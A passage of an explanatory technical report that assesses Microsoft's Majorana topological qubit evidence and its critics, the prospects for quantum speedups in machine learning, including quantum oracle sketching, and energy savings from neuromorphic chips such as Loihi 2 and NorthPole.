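Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, presented further data at the American Physical Society's meeting in March. According to the society's account, the theorist Jason Alicea thought the measurements were useful as tools but wanted a "much higher threshold for claiming the discovery of a topological qubit". Henry Legg of the University of St Andrews told the meeting that any company claiming to have a topological qubit in 2025 was "essentially selling a fairytale", according to Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft’s new topological quantum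 chip*.

In July 2025 Microsoft released a preprint with both Z and X measurements on a tetron made with aluminium. The Z lifetime was 12.4 milliseconds and the X lifetime was 14.5 microseconds, more than 800 times shorter. Microsoft attributed the limit on Z to stray electrons and the limit on X to overlap between the ends of each wire. The result was useful because it quantified the weaker of the two measurements.

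### Majorana 2

Microsoft announced its next chip, Majorana 2, on 2 June 2026. The main change was replacing the aluminium with lead, which has a much larger superconducting gap. The team also grew the semiconductor on a different base and added a layer containing antimony, both to enlarge the topological gap.

| | Aluminium | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of the superconductor itself | about 300 µeV | about 1,300 µeV |
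| Topological gap, where it is largest | about 30 µeV | about 70 µeV |
| Z lifetime | 1 to 12 milliseconds | about 20 seconds |
| X lifetime | 14.5 microseconds | about 180 microseconds (unpublished) |

The Z lifetime comes from one wire of one tetron. The team injected single electrons into the wire at a steady rate and saw the capacitance jump in step. The jumps were strong at some magnetic fields and absent at others, and the pattern repeated at about the spacing expected from the size of the loop. They then turned off the injection and waited for the parity to switch by itself. They recorded 324 intervals between switches, which gave a characteristic time of 22 seconds, and some intervals lasted more than a minute.

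This is strong evidence that lead keeps stray electrons away, but much weaker evidence for topological protection. Microsoft's team attributes the improvement of more than a thousandfold to lead's larger superconducting gap, which makes electron pairs harder to break, and to stray electrons pairing up again faster. The team says the changes designed to enlarge the topological gap had only a secondary effect on the number of stray electrons. A good superconducting wire with no Majorana zero modes could therefore plausibly show a similar gain.

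The preprint's map of the topological phase comes from a separate test wire 3 micrometres long. In the tetron, the team used a new radio-frequency method to look for low-energy states at both ends of the wire. Over a range of magnetic fields and voltages, they found such states with an energy splitting too small to measure, below about 1 µeV. A topological wire should show this result, and an ordinary state would usually need careful tuning to produce it. But the model behind the method also applies to a single low-energy state in a wire that isn't topological.

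Even a splitting below 1 µeV could be far too large. Stanescu and Tewari calculate that if each wire had a splitting of only 0.1 µeV, an idle qubit prepared in a definite X state would rotate noticeably away from it in about 3 nanoseconds. Engineers could correct for a steady rotation, but not for one that fluctuates unpredictably.

The preprint leaves X measurements on the lead device to future work and predicts that the X lifetime could improve more than tenfold. Stanescu and Tewari cite a figure of about 180 microseconds, which they mark as unpublished. That would be a 12-fold gain, consistent with the prediction, but the X lifetime would still be about 100,000 times shorter than the Z lifetime. Since the X lifetime should vary with the inverse square of the splitting, a 12-fold gain suggests that the splitting fell only about 3.5-fold.

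Microsoft gives about 1 microsecond as a typical operation time. At that speed, the chance of a random switch during one operation would be 1 in 20 million for Z but about 1 in 180 for X. The X figure is several times the error rate of two-qubit operations on the physical qubits of Quantinuum's Helios. This comparison is rough, but the X figure matters more than the Z figure because a long lifetime along one axis doesn't make up for frequent errors along the other.

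Stanescu and Tewari blame disorder for the short X lifetime. They think impurities probably spread the Majorana zero modes over distances comparable to the device's length. The wire might then meet a reasonable definition of "topological" without having any of the practical benefits.

Even the 180-microsecond figure may overstate how long the qubit lasts. *Measurement-induced enhancement of the X-parity lifetime in a Majorana tetron* (Laubscher, Sau and Das Sarma, 2026) models what happens while the quantum dot is connected. The dot gives the two X states different energies, so the qubit switches only if noise supplies the difference. Electrical noise in these devices is mostly slow and rarely does so. Disconnecting the dot removes this energy difference, and slow noise can then disturb the qubit. In the model, a tetron with an X lifetime of microseconds during measurement could lose its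 coherence within tens of nanoseconds when idle.

That conclusion depends on electrical noise changing the splitting, an effect that Microsoft's earlier model left out. Leaving it out is reasonable if the zero modes are well separated, but that is disputed. The calculation therefore does not prove that Microsoft's idle qubits are short-lived, though it does mean that lifetimes measured with the dot connected cannot show that the idle qubits are long-lived.

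### Legg's critique

On 24 June 2026 *Nature* published a formal criticism by Legg with a reply from Microsoft. Press accounts differ on which paper he was criticising. Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up* says the paper was published that same month. But *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft’s quantum computing claims* (2026), an announcement from Legg's own university, St Andrews, identifies it as the February 2025 paper behind Majorana 1. Majorana 2 had appeared only as a preprint. Legg's criticism therefore doesn't directly test the new measurements, although Microsoft used the same gap protocol in developing the lead devices.

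According to PostQuantum, an industry blog, Legg argues that the raw conductance data from the regions where Microsoft read the parity look disordered and show no clear gap. Without a gap, stray electrons could enter freely and the wire would have no protected parity to read. He also reports coding errors in the analysis and argues that the protocol's result can depend on the range of magnetic fields and voltages included. Other structures, such as ordinary quantum dots, could produce similar signals.

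Microsoft had answered earlier versions of these objections in April 2025. It conceded that its software had used one averaging setting for real data and another for simulations. When the team reran the simulations with the correct setting, they found one false positive in about 700 regions, which shows that this particular coding error had very little effect.

The reply about ranges is less complete. Microsoft Quantum's *Response to recent comments* explains that wider scans give better estimates of the gap but take too long, so the first scan determines the range of the second. It argues that small changes to the range may move the edge of a region without making false positives noticeably more common. This defends the protocol's average performance over many simulated wires, but the February 2025 paper relied on two sets of parity measurements from one device and one from another. If a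 reasonable choice of range makes one of the measured regions appear to have no gap, a low average error rate does not establish whether that region has one.

According to Hackaday's *Microsoft’s Topological Quantum Computing Claims Once Again In Question*, Microsoft mainly argues in its published reply that the protocol is used only to tune the device, not to interpret the radio-frequency readings. Those readings could be correct measurements of parity even if the protocol had chosen the wrong region, but then they could not by themselves establish that the wire is topological. Stanescu and Tewari call a signal that depends on parity and repeats with the magnetic field a necessary condition for Majorana zero modes, and other theorists have predicted similar signals from overlapping modes in disordered wires. Microsoft therefore needs either the protocol or new evidence to show that its qubit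 is topological.

The University of Pittsburgh physicist Sergey Frolov, who had no part in the criticism or the reply, told Scientific American that the criticism shows the 2025 paper has "no scientific value" and that it probably needs to be retracted. The technical objections don't require that conclusion. A working method for reading parity would be useful whatever state the wire is in, as Alicea had said of the measurements a year earlier. Legg's criticism is most damaging to the claim that the device was a topological qubit, a claim *Nature*'s editors had already declined to endorse.

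Nayak told Scientific American that Microsoft stands by its results and its roadmap. The company now aims to demonstrate "scalable, practical quantum computing" by 2029, but Legg says the underlying physics cannot support that date. Nayak also pointed to Microsoft's place in the final stage of DARPA's testing programme and said DARPA's experts had examined both public and proprietary results.

DARPA's decision deserves some weight because its experts saw data that the critics have not seen. However, DARPA selected Microsoft for the final stage in February 2025, before the company published its X lifetimes, and selection means only that DARPA considers the plan worth testing.

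### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Microsoft could start by alternating X and Z measurements on one tetron. If the team measured Z twice in a row, the results should agree. If they then measured X and returned to Z, the new Z result should match the old one only half the time. Seeing this pattern consistently would show that the device behaves as a qubit, but it would not prove that the qubit is topological, since a pair of ordinary trapped states might behave the same way.

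The decisive test is whether longer wires protect the qubit better. Microsoft could build tetrons that differ as little as possible except in wire length, for example 2, 3.5, 5 and 7 micrometres. The team would prepare each tetron in a definite X state, disconnect the quantum dot, wait, then reconnect the dot and measure X again. Disconnecting the dot matters because of the effect Laubscher and colleagues describe. In a topological device, each added micrometre should divide the splitting by roughly the same factor, and the idle X lifetime should rise steeply until another kind of noise limits it. If impurities were producing the states, the lifetime should vary irregularly from wire to wire or stop improving early.

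The team would need to test several devices of each length, since a single wire could give a misleading result by chance. It should also fix the measurement ranges in advance and report the devices that fail, because the retraction and Legg's critique both centred on the choice of data.

With longer wires, the current through the whole wire may become too weak for the gap protocol. A Z measurement also needs a quantum dot about as long as the wire, and lengthening the dot makes its energy levels harder to separate. To avoid these problems, Stanescu and Tewari propose replacing the H with four parallel wires joined at one end, which leaves the zero modes at the four free ends. In their simulations of a simpler two-wire version, this design reduced the splitting about a hundredfold, comparable to doubling the length of the wires. Nobody has yet built the four-wire design.

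### What a working topological qubit would change

If Microsoft succeeds, its qubits will make quantum computers smaller and cheaper. The estimate of 900,000 physical qubits for breaking RSA-2048 assumed error rates like those on Helios. The table shows how that number would fall with better qubits, assuming the same colour code and error threshold.

| Physical error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Total for about 1,400 logical qubits |
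|---|---|---|
| As on Helios | 661 | 900,000 |
| 10 times lower | 181 | 250,000 |
| 100 times lower | 73 | 100,000 |
| No errors | 1 | 1,400 |

The last row is a limit that real devices will not reach, and it leaves out T gates. Parity measurements on tetrons provide only Clifford operations, so even perfect Majorana zero modes would need extra qubits and steps to produce reliable T gates. Still, a hundredfold improvement in error rates would make a useful machine much easier to build, and Microsoft says its qubits are small enough to fit millions on one chip.

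Such a machine would still be slow at ordinary arithmetic. If 1,400 perfect qubits each performed one operation per microsecond, together they would perform 1.4 billion a second. A single B200 accelerator performs almost two million times as many. The quantum machine would still help break codes, because an efficient quantum algorithm for that already exists. Its effect on AI depends on whether quantum algorithms can do something AI needs in far fewer steps.

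## Whether quantum computers could speed up machine learning

Training a large language model is mostly matrix multiplication. GPT-3 consists of about 175 billion numbers called weights, arranged in matrices. During training, accelerators represent each piece of text as numbers and multiply these by the matrices, layer after layer, to predict the next word. They compare the prediction with the real text, work backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust every weight slightly.

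GPT-3's developers trained it on about 300 billion words and word fragments, in about 100,000 rounds of adjustment. So training involves taking in a vast amount of ordinary data, doing simple arithmetic on it and producing billions of ordinary numbers, all of which quantum computers do badly.

### Loading data and reading out answers

Quantum machine learning appeals to researchers because a few qubits can be in a combination of many states. Forty qubits have about a trillion possible states, each with an amplitude, a number that determines how likely a measurement is to find that state. If each amplitude stored one number from a dataset, 40 qubits would represent about a trillion numbers, and a single operation could act on all of them.

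But a quantum computer first has to load the numbers into the amplitudes, which is called the data-loading problem. Setting a trillion unrelated amplitudes takes roughly a trillion operations, which cancels the benefit of processing them all at once. Many proposed algorithms assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which could look up many stored entries in superposition. Building one at scale would require error correction throughout.

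Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, estimated how fast a good future quantum computer could read data. They assumed a machine with 10,000 logical qubits that all perform an operation every 10 microseconds. It could read about 1 gigabit per second, compared with 10,000 gigabits per second for a single Nvidia A100, an accelerator from 2020.

For example, the imagined quantum computer has far too few qubits to store GPT-3's weights, so it would have to read them again in every round. At 16 bits per weight, one reading would take 47 minutes, compared with 0.3 seconds from the A100's memory. Over 100,000 rounds, reading the weights alone would take nine years.

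Getting answers out is also slow. Measuring 40 qubits yields only 40 bits and destroys the combination, so recovering a trillion amplitudes would mean repeating the calculation an enormous number of times. Quantum computers are therefore best suited to problems with short inputs, short answers and a lot of computation in between. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein wrote in 2016 that the interesting quantum computations are "big computations on small data", and he repeats the remark in *Credits and miscredits*.

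### How large the speedup must be

Quantum operations are so slow that any advantage must come from needing fewer of them. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on a US research workshop, reaches the same conclusion.

Grover's search algorithm is the most widely applicable way for a quantum computer to save operations. If only one of N combinations opens a lock, an ordinary computer may have to try nearly all of them, but Grover's algorithm needs about √N tries. Many proposals for faster machine learning rely on this quadratic speedup. In *Of course Grover's algorithm offers a quantum advantage!*, Aaronson wrote that the speedup is proven for problems where the computer can only test candidates. He was replying to a 2023 preprint that argued the algorithm offers no advantage even in theory. He agreed that a practical gain in the medium term would need error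 correction with much less overhead, or a way to avoid error correction.

To see why, suppose an ordinary accelerator performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what a B200 sustains in training. Suppose a quantum computer performs 10⁵ logical operations a second, which is about 20,000 times faster than Quantinuum's Helios today. If testing one candidate takes M operations, then:

classical time = N × M / 10¹⁵ seconds

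quantum time = √N × M / 10⁵ seconds

The two run times are equal when √N is 10¹⁰, so the quantum computer is faster only if the search covers more than 10²⁰ candidates. At that size, both machines take M × 10⁵ seconds, where M is the number of operations per test. That is 28 hours if each test takes one operation and about three years if it takes 1,000.

Tests in machine learning usually take far more operations. Checking how well GPT-3 predicts a single word takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations, so a quantum search over the model's possible settings would have to run for about a billion years to match a classical search.

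The comparison gets worse for quantum computers as both sides add machines. A thousand accelerators can split the candidates between them and finish a thousand times sooner. A thousand quantum computers doing the same would finish only about 32 times sooner, because each one's search time is proportional to the square root of the number of candidates it searches.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, give a general formula:

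break-even time = t_Q × (t_Q / t_C)^(1/(d−1))

Here t_Q and t_C are the times that one test takes on the quantum and classical machines. The order of the speedup, d, is 2 for a quadratic speedup and 4 for a quartic one. With a quartic speedup, the number of tests the classical computer needs is the fourth power of the number the quantum computer needs. The table compares their results with the example above and with the figures of Hoefler and colleagues.

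| Calculation | Classical competitor | Break-even, quadratic | Break-even, quartic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above, 1,000 operations per test | one accelerator | 3 years | 22 seconds |
| Babbush and colleagues, 100 operations per test | one processor core | 2.4 hours | 1.4 seconds |
| Babbush and colleagues, an optimisation problem | one processor core | 320 days | 2.9 minutes |
| Babbush and colleagues, the same problem | a million times faster | 880,000 years | 4.9 hours |
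| Hoefler and colleagues, one 16-bit multiplication per test | one specialised chip | 2 months | under a second |

The 2.4-hour figure is optimistic because it assumes that the test takes very little computation and that the competing ordinary computer is slower than a laptop. Babbush and colleagues point out that an error-corrected quantum computer would probably need thousands of ordinary processors to decode its errors. If 3,000 of those processors worked on the problem instead, the break-even time would rise to a year.

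Hoefler and colleagues asked how complicated each test could be if a quantum computer had to outperform a classical one within about two weeks. With a quadratic speedup, the limit was 68 operations on single bits, a fifth of the number needed for one 16-bit multiplication. They concluded that many current approaches to training machine learning models are likely dead ends for quantum computers.

Much faster quantum hardware could change this. Babbush and colleagues found that making the slowest quantum operations a thousand times faster would cut the break-even time for the optimisation problem from 880 years to 7.7 hours, even against a classical competitor with a thousand times the speed of one core. They thought this would probably require a significant breakthrough. A better algorithm would help more, since with a quartic speedup even their hardest case would break even in an afternoon.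 It therefore matters most whether machine learning has any speedups that large.

### Dequantisation

For about a decade, quantum computers seemed able to speed up many machine learning tasks. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations, which appear throughout statistics and machine learning. Under the right conditions, its running time grows with the logarithm of the number of equations, so going from a thousand equations to a million about doubles it. Other researchers used similar methods to design quantum algorithms for classifying data, finding its main patterns and recommending products.

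The recommendation algorithm by Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash looked especially promising. It assumes that a few underlying tastes explain most of the ratings in a huge table of users and products. It could suggest a product in time that grew with the logarithm of the table's size, and no known classical method was nearly as fast.

Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, found a classical algorithm for making recommendations. The quantum algorithm for the same task relied on a data structure that could quickly load the ratings into amplitudes. In *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018), Tang showed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked.

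For example, a quantum state storing the numbers 3 and 4 has amplitudes of 3/5 and 4/5, and measuring it gives the first position with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. An ordinary computer with the right data structure can pick positions with the same probabilities. When a few patterns dominate a table, a modest random sample of this kind is enough to approximate the whole table. The exponential speedup had therefore come from the assumption about loading data.

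Researchers call this process dequantisation and have since applied it to many other algorithms. *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) calls this part of the field "a cautionary tale about data access". *A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (2026) extends dequantisation to a method for choosing the features that a learning algorithm uses.

Dequantisation leaves some room for quantum computers. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) concludes that the remaining gap is quartic and that this limit is exact. A quartic speedup could be useful, according to the break-even calculation. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) adds that dequantised algorithms seem to be slower in practice than the best ordinary methods, so they may be a poor guide to real performance. But a useful quantum computer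 would have to beat those faster methods and would still need an efficient way to load the data.

The original linear-equations algorithm also has no obvious use. In a December 2025 paper on quantum applications, Babbush and others reported that they knew of no promising real-world use for it with a speedup better than quadratic. Researchers had cited the algorithm more than 4,000 times, according to *Quantum advantage on classical data*, a newsletter article that quotes the paper.

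### Quantum models that are hard to train

Another approach replaces the neural network with a quantum circuit. The circuit's operations have adjustable angles, which an ordinary computer tunes much as developers tune a network's weights. This approach does not rely on Grover's algorithm, and it might work well, as deep learning did, even without a proof that it is faster.

The main difficulty is the barren plateau, where changing any one of the circuit's angles barely affects the error. This happens in large circuits with no special structure, and the effect of each change shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. Improving the circuit requires measuring whether raising or lowering an angle reduces the error, and because each measurement is random, detecting a tiny effect takes many runs. In a typical case, every extra qubit doubles the number of runs, and a 50-qubit circuit needs about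 10¹⁵ runs to adjust one angle. At a million runs a second, that would take more than 30 years.

Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit, but Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that the known ways of doing so tend to make the circuit simple enough for an ordinary computer to simulate. Their argument covers only the designs they studied, so a better design remains possible.

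### Quantum oracle sketching

The best evidence in favour of quantum machine learning is *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026), by a team at Google, Caltech, MIT and the company Oratomic that included Babbush and McClean. The team proved that a small quantum computer can do certain learning tasks for which any ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory. Unlike most claims of quantum advantage, the proof does not rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard for ordinary computers.

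Quantum oracle sketching loads data without storing it. Suppose a dataset labels each of a million items 0 or 1. Twenty qubits have just over a million basis states, so each item can have its own. The goal is to flip the sign of the amplitude for every item labelled 1. Many quantum algorithms need this operation, called an oracle, to look up the data.

Samples arrive one at a time, in random order and with repeats. When an item labelled 1 arrives, the computer rotates the phase of that item's amplitude by a small angle and discards the sample. An item labelled 0 causes no rotation. If the computer is going to see 100 million samples, each item will appear about 100 times, so the computer rotates by 1.8 degrees each time. By the end, the phase of every item labelled 1 has rotated by about 180 degrees, which flips the sign of its amplitude.

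Some items will appear 90 times and others 110, so the result is only approximate. In general, such random errors could ruin the calculation unless the number of samples grew with the square of the number of items. But here each rotation affects only one item's amplitude, so errors don't build up across items. The total error is roughly the number of items divided by the number of samples.

An algorithm usually needs to look up the data more than once, and each lookup uses fresh samples. It must also be more accurate, because the errors add up. For N items, Q lookups and a total error of ε, the number of samples is:

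samples ∝ N × Q² / ε

Ten lookups therefore need about 100 times as many samples as one. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the Q² in this formula. They also developed a way to read out the result by measuring many copies of the final quantum state and building a small model that an ordinary computer can use for later predictions.

### The classification theorem

The main result for machine learning concerns sorting items into two groups. Each of N items has D features, most of them zero, and a label of +1 or −1. For film reviews, the features might record which words appear, and the label might say whether the review is positive. The learner gives every feature a weight and predicts the label from the sign of the weighted sum. It chooses the weights w to minimise:

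‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

X is the table of features, y is the list of labels and λ sets the penalty for large weights. The method is standard and predates deep learning.

According to the theorem, a quantum computer can do this using roughly N samples and a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log D. No ordinary computer with memory of about D^0.99 or less can solve every such problem from the same number of samples. The theorem requires that the equations not be too sensitive to small errors, that the labels fit the features reasonably well, and that the item to classify not lie too close to the boundary between the groups.

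The proof spreads each useful piece of information across blocks of noisy samples. An ordinary computer has to store part of one block until it can combine that part with the next block, and with a small memory it loses too much. The quantum computer stores a trace of every sample in its amplitudes. In a second version, the data keep changing while the rule for classifying them stays nearly the same. An ordinary computer with too little memory also needs vastly more samples in this version.

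These hard cases were built for the proof. Zhao and colleagues correctly argue that any general method must be able to handle them, but someone classifying film reviews only needs a method that works on film reviews. The theorem does not rule out an ordinary program that classifies them with little memory.

### Film reviews and blood cells

The team therefore also compared how much memory different methods needed to reach a given accuracy on real data, including film reviews from IMDb and gene activity in about 68,000 human blood cells. The quantum method used fewer than 60 logical qubits. Ordinary methods that process samples one at a time needed about 10,000 times as many units of memory, and methods that store the dataset needed about a million times as many.

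The team used an exact classical calculation to get the results, because the quantum method provably converges to the same answer. Nobody ran the quantum circuits, which are too large to simulate. The team separately worked out how many qubits the quantum version would use. For a table of 50,000 reviews and 100,000 words, with no word in more than 30,000 reviews, their formula gives 54 qubits.

The ordinary memory involved would fit on any phone. Zhao and colleagues count one logical qubit as equal to one stored number. Ten thousand times 60 is 600,000 numbers, which take up about 2.4 megabytes, and a million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up about 240 megabytes. Sixty logical qubits, if protected as well as those needed to break RSA-2048, would require about 40,000 physical qubits of Helios's quality.

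The comparison also used general-purpose classical methods. Two of them, which concentrate memory on the most informative words or genes, improved accuracy by up to 7 percentage points but still needed far more memory than the quantum method. The team left methods tailored to particular datasets for later work.

The advantage would matter more on much larger problems. In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao writes that 300 logical qubits could outperform an ordinary computer built from every atom in the observable universe, but that this would require a dataset and processing time on the same scale.

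### What the memory saving means for AI

Processing time is already a problem at the scale of today's AI. Developers train large language models on roughly 10¹³ words and word fragments. A quantum computer processing 10,000 samples a second would need 32 years to process that many once. This rate optimistically assumes only ten logical operations per sample at the speed used in the break-even example. Ten lookups would increase the time to 3,200 years.

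Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory may be faster in practice. They also note that many of the rotations can happen in any order, so several could perhaps run at once. If the data come from a slow instrument, the quantum computer only has to keep up with that instrument. But Zhao and colleagues' example is the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data an hour and discards almost all of it. One petabyte an hour is about 2,200 gigabits a second, over two thousand times what the future machine imagined by Hoefler and colleagues could read.

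A more basic limitation is that the theorems cover only linear methods. Large neural networks depend on nonlinear steps between their layers, and nobody has extended the proof to them. Memory is a serious constraint in training these networks, mainly because accelerators must hold the weights and intermediate results. Quantum oracle sketching instead saves the memory that a linear method would use for its data or weights. According to Quantum Frontiers, the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for systems such as large language models.

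Zhao compares quantum machine learning today to the years before deep learning, when researchers relied on methods they could analyse because they lacked the computing power to experiment. Large quantum computers might lead to discoveries that nobody can now predict. This is a fair reason not to set the probability of a quantum speedup to zero, but it doesn't help forecasters much in choosing a number.

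### Follow-up work

Several groups have since tested or extended the result. In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) tried to compile the method for existing hardware. The method needs the quantum state to survive while the whole stream of data arrives, and each sample must control the next operation, but most current machines run complete circuits submitted in advance. Markidis therefore collected the samples on an ordinary computer and built the circuit from them, which gives up the proven memory advantage.

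His test task was to match DNA sequences descended from the same parent. In simulation, the method found the right family 99% of the time with 8,192 samples, about half the number of short DNA segments in the dataset. But even for a smaller dataset that fitted on nine qubits, 1,024 samples required circuits with about 400,000 to 960,000 layers of operations after he combined repeated samples. Helios can run about 1,500 operations on physical qubits. A better compiler could probably shorten the circuits a good deal, but they would have to be several hundred times shorter to run on Helios.

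In *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams*, Bouland, Ding and Jain (2026) question how widely the theorem applies. They point out that its proof that the task is hard for classical computers requires samples that arrive in blocks with a particular structure. The proof does not cover independent samples or a randomly shuffled dataset, and developers normally shuffle their training data.

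Shuffling the order of the data can remove a quantum advantage entirely. Voronova (2026), in *Four Ways to Stream*, describes a problem in which a computer reads a long list of bits and answers questions about pairs of them. If all the bits come before the questions, an ordinary computer has to store many of them. If the bits and questions are mixed at random, it can wait for an early question and store only the two bits needed to answer it.

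Bouland and colleagues proved that an exponential quantum advantage in memory can persist when the input is in random order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the first sketch of the classical half of the proof. But their main problem is to find a codeword that satisfies a set of random constraints, which is far from ordinary machine learning. Their result leaves open whether the advantage for classification also persists when the data are shuffled.

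Voronova also studied quantum memories that must answer many questions. Reading an answer destroys the memory's state, so for the problem she analysed, a machine that receives all its data before any questions needs a number of qubits proportional to the number of questions. If data keep arriving, the machine can rebuild a small state between questions. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem for classification by producing a compact, ordinary model that can be reused, but tasks without such a model could still face it.

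*Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026) extends the approach to properties of networks, and *Quantum Computing for Network Security Classification* (2026) applies it to detecting attacks in internet traffic. The security study estimates a large memory saving at similar accuracy, but warns against reading this as a gain in speed. It also leaves out the cost of building the quantum hardware for data access.

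### Simulating molecules and materials

Quantum computers could also help AI indirectly, by simulating molecules and materials. These obey quantum mechanics, so a quantum computer can represent their electrons directly, while an ordinary computer needs memory that grows exponentially with the number of electrons to simulate them exactly. Such simulations avoid the data-loading problem because the input is only a short description of the atoms and their positions, and the answer may be a single number such as an energy. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising use of quantum computers.

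There is good theoretical support for a quantum advantage in finding the states that quantum systems settle into when cooled, where no small change lowers the energy. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) describes a proof that quantum computers can find such states efficiently. Ordinary computers cannot do so in general unless they can efficiently solve everything that quantum computers can, which most theorists doubt. However, the result covers the hardest cases, and approximations on ordinary computers work well for many of the molecules that chemists study.

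The necessary machines are still years away. According to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026), some specific simulations should become useful with a million to a billion quantum operations, and broad benefits in chemistry and materials should come with a billion to a trillion. IBM plans to reach a billion operations in 2033.

Such a machine could generate training data for AI. AI models can already predict the properties of molecules, but they learn mostly from approximate calculations, which are least reliable when electrons interact strongly. Accurate quantum results could help correct the resulting errors. The supply would be small at first, since a machine that needed five days for an energy calculation like the one for FeMoco could do only about 70 a year. Smaller molecules and faster machines would raise that number. Even a few very accurate results can be valuable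 when a model has already learned from millions of approximate ones.

Such data would make AI better at chemistry. They would help much less with the abilities that most forecasts of AI progress track, such as writing software and doing research, because developers train those abilities mainly on text, code and tasks with checkable answers.

Better chips would have a broader effect, because they would raise the number of operations per dollar for every kind of AI. Quantum simulation might identify a material that switches with less energy or carries signals with less resistance. Finding one would probably take large simulations that no existing quantum computer can run. If a quantum computer could run them in 2033, chip-makers would still have to produce the material, fit it into their manufacturing process and build factories for it, so the price of computing would probably not fall as a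 result until the 2040s.

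## Neuromorphic chips: Loihi 2, NorthPole and analogue memory arrays

Neuromorphic chips suit AI workloads better than quantum computers do, because they already run neural networks. Their main attraction is lower energy use. But companies use the name for three quite different kinds of machine, and a good result from one kind is weak evidence about the others.

### How the chips save energy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a GPU normally has to move all the model's weights from its memory chips to its arithmetic circuits. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes, and moving that much data uses far more energy than multiplying it. Companies reduce the energy per token by batching, which means using each weight for many users' requests each time it is moved, but each user then waits longer for the next token.

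Intel's Loihi 2, a digital chip for spiking networks, saves energy by computing only when signals arrive. Each neuron in a spiking network keeps a running total of the pulses it receives, and the total leaks away over time. If it passes a threshold, the neuron sends out a pulse and starts again from zero. A silent neuron creates no work for the neurons it connects to, and the chip also skips connections with a weight of zero:

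operations performed = operations in the full network × share of signals that are active × share of weights that are not zero

If both shares are a tenth, the chip performs 1% of the operations.

IBM's NorthPole multiplies matrices digitally, as a GPU does, instead of using pulses, but each of its 256 cores has its own memory beside the arithmetic circuits. The whole model stays in that memory, so the chip does not have to fetch weights from off-chip memory. Loihi 2 also keeps memory beside its cores and gets some of the same benefit.

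Analogue arrays do the multiplication inside the memory. Engineers set each memory cell's conductance, which is how easily it lets current through, to represent a weight. They then apply voltages that represent the inputs. The current through a cell equals its voltage times its conductance, and currents that meet on the same wire add up:

current in a column = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃ + …

Suppose two cells on the same wire have conductances of 10 and 4 microsiemens and receive 0.2 and 0.5 volts. Each passes 2 microamps, so the wire carries 4 microamps, which is the sum of the voltages weighted by the conductances. An array with hundreds of columns computes all their sums in one step, which multiplies the input voltages by a whole matrix.

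### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran a language model with 370 million parameters on 24 Loihi 2 chips. They reported that it ran up to three times as fast as a transformer, the standard design for language models, and used about half the energy per token. The transformer ran on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU board for devices such as robots. The team presented the results as a workshop poster and called them preliminary.

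The model avoids matrix multiplication by restricting each weight in its large matrices to −c, 0 or c, where c is a constant. The chip can then add an input, subtract it or skip it, and rescale the total afterwards. About 35% of the weights are zero.

The model also drops attention, the part of a transformer that compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Instead it keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with every token:

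new state = f × old state + (1 − f) × new information

The model calculates f, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token, and a higher f preserves more information from earlier tokens. The computation per token therefore stays the same however long the text gets, whereas a transformer must process more earlier tokens as the text grows.

The table shows the results for generating text for one user at a time. The ranges cover texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens.

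| Hardware and model | Tokens per second | Millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips, 370M model without matrix multiplication | 41.5 | 405 |
| Jetson, 400M transformer | 13 to 15 | 719 to 1,200 |
| Jetson, 500M transformer | 13 to 15 | 785 to 1,200 |
| H100, the same 370M model | 13 to 14 | 9,800 to 10,100 |
| H100, 370M transformer | 21 to 23 | 5,500 to 8,200 |

The H100 results in the Loihi comparison look too weak for such a powerful chip. Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, got 406 tokens per second from one H100, also for a single user, with a model eight times larger. They used well-optimised software and 4-bit weights. The H100 in the Loihi comparison must have spent nearly all its time waiting, so its energy figures are a poor guide to how much energy GPUs need.

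The Jetson may have had a similar problem. A transformer with 500 million 16-bit weights takes up 1 gigabyte, so at 15 tokens per second the board was reading about 15 gigabytes a second, while its memory can supply at least 68. Better software could plausibly have made up the whole difference in speed, and storing the weights in 4 bits would have cut the data read per token to a quarter.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the chip with the effect of the model. Abreu and colleagues could not run their model on the Jetson because the board did not support the software the model needed. They ran transformers there instead, using 16-bit numbers, while their model on Loihi used 8-bit weights.

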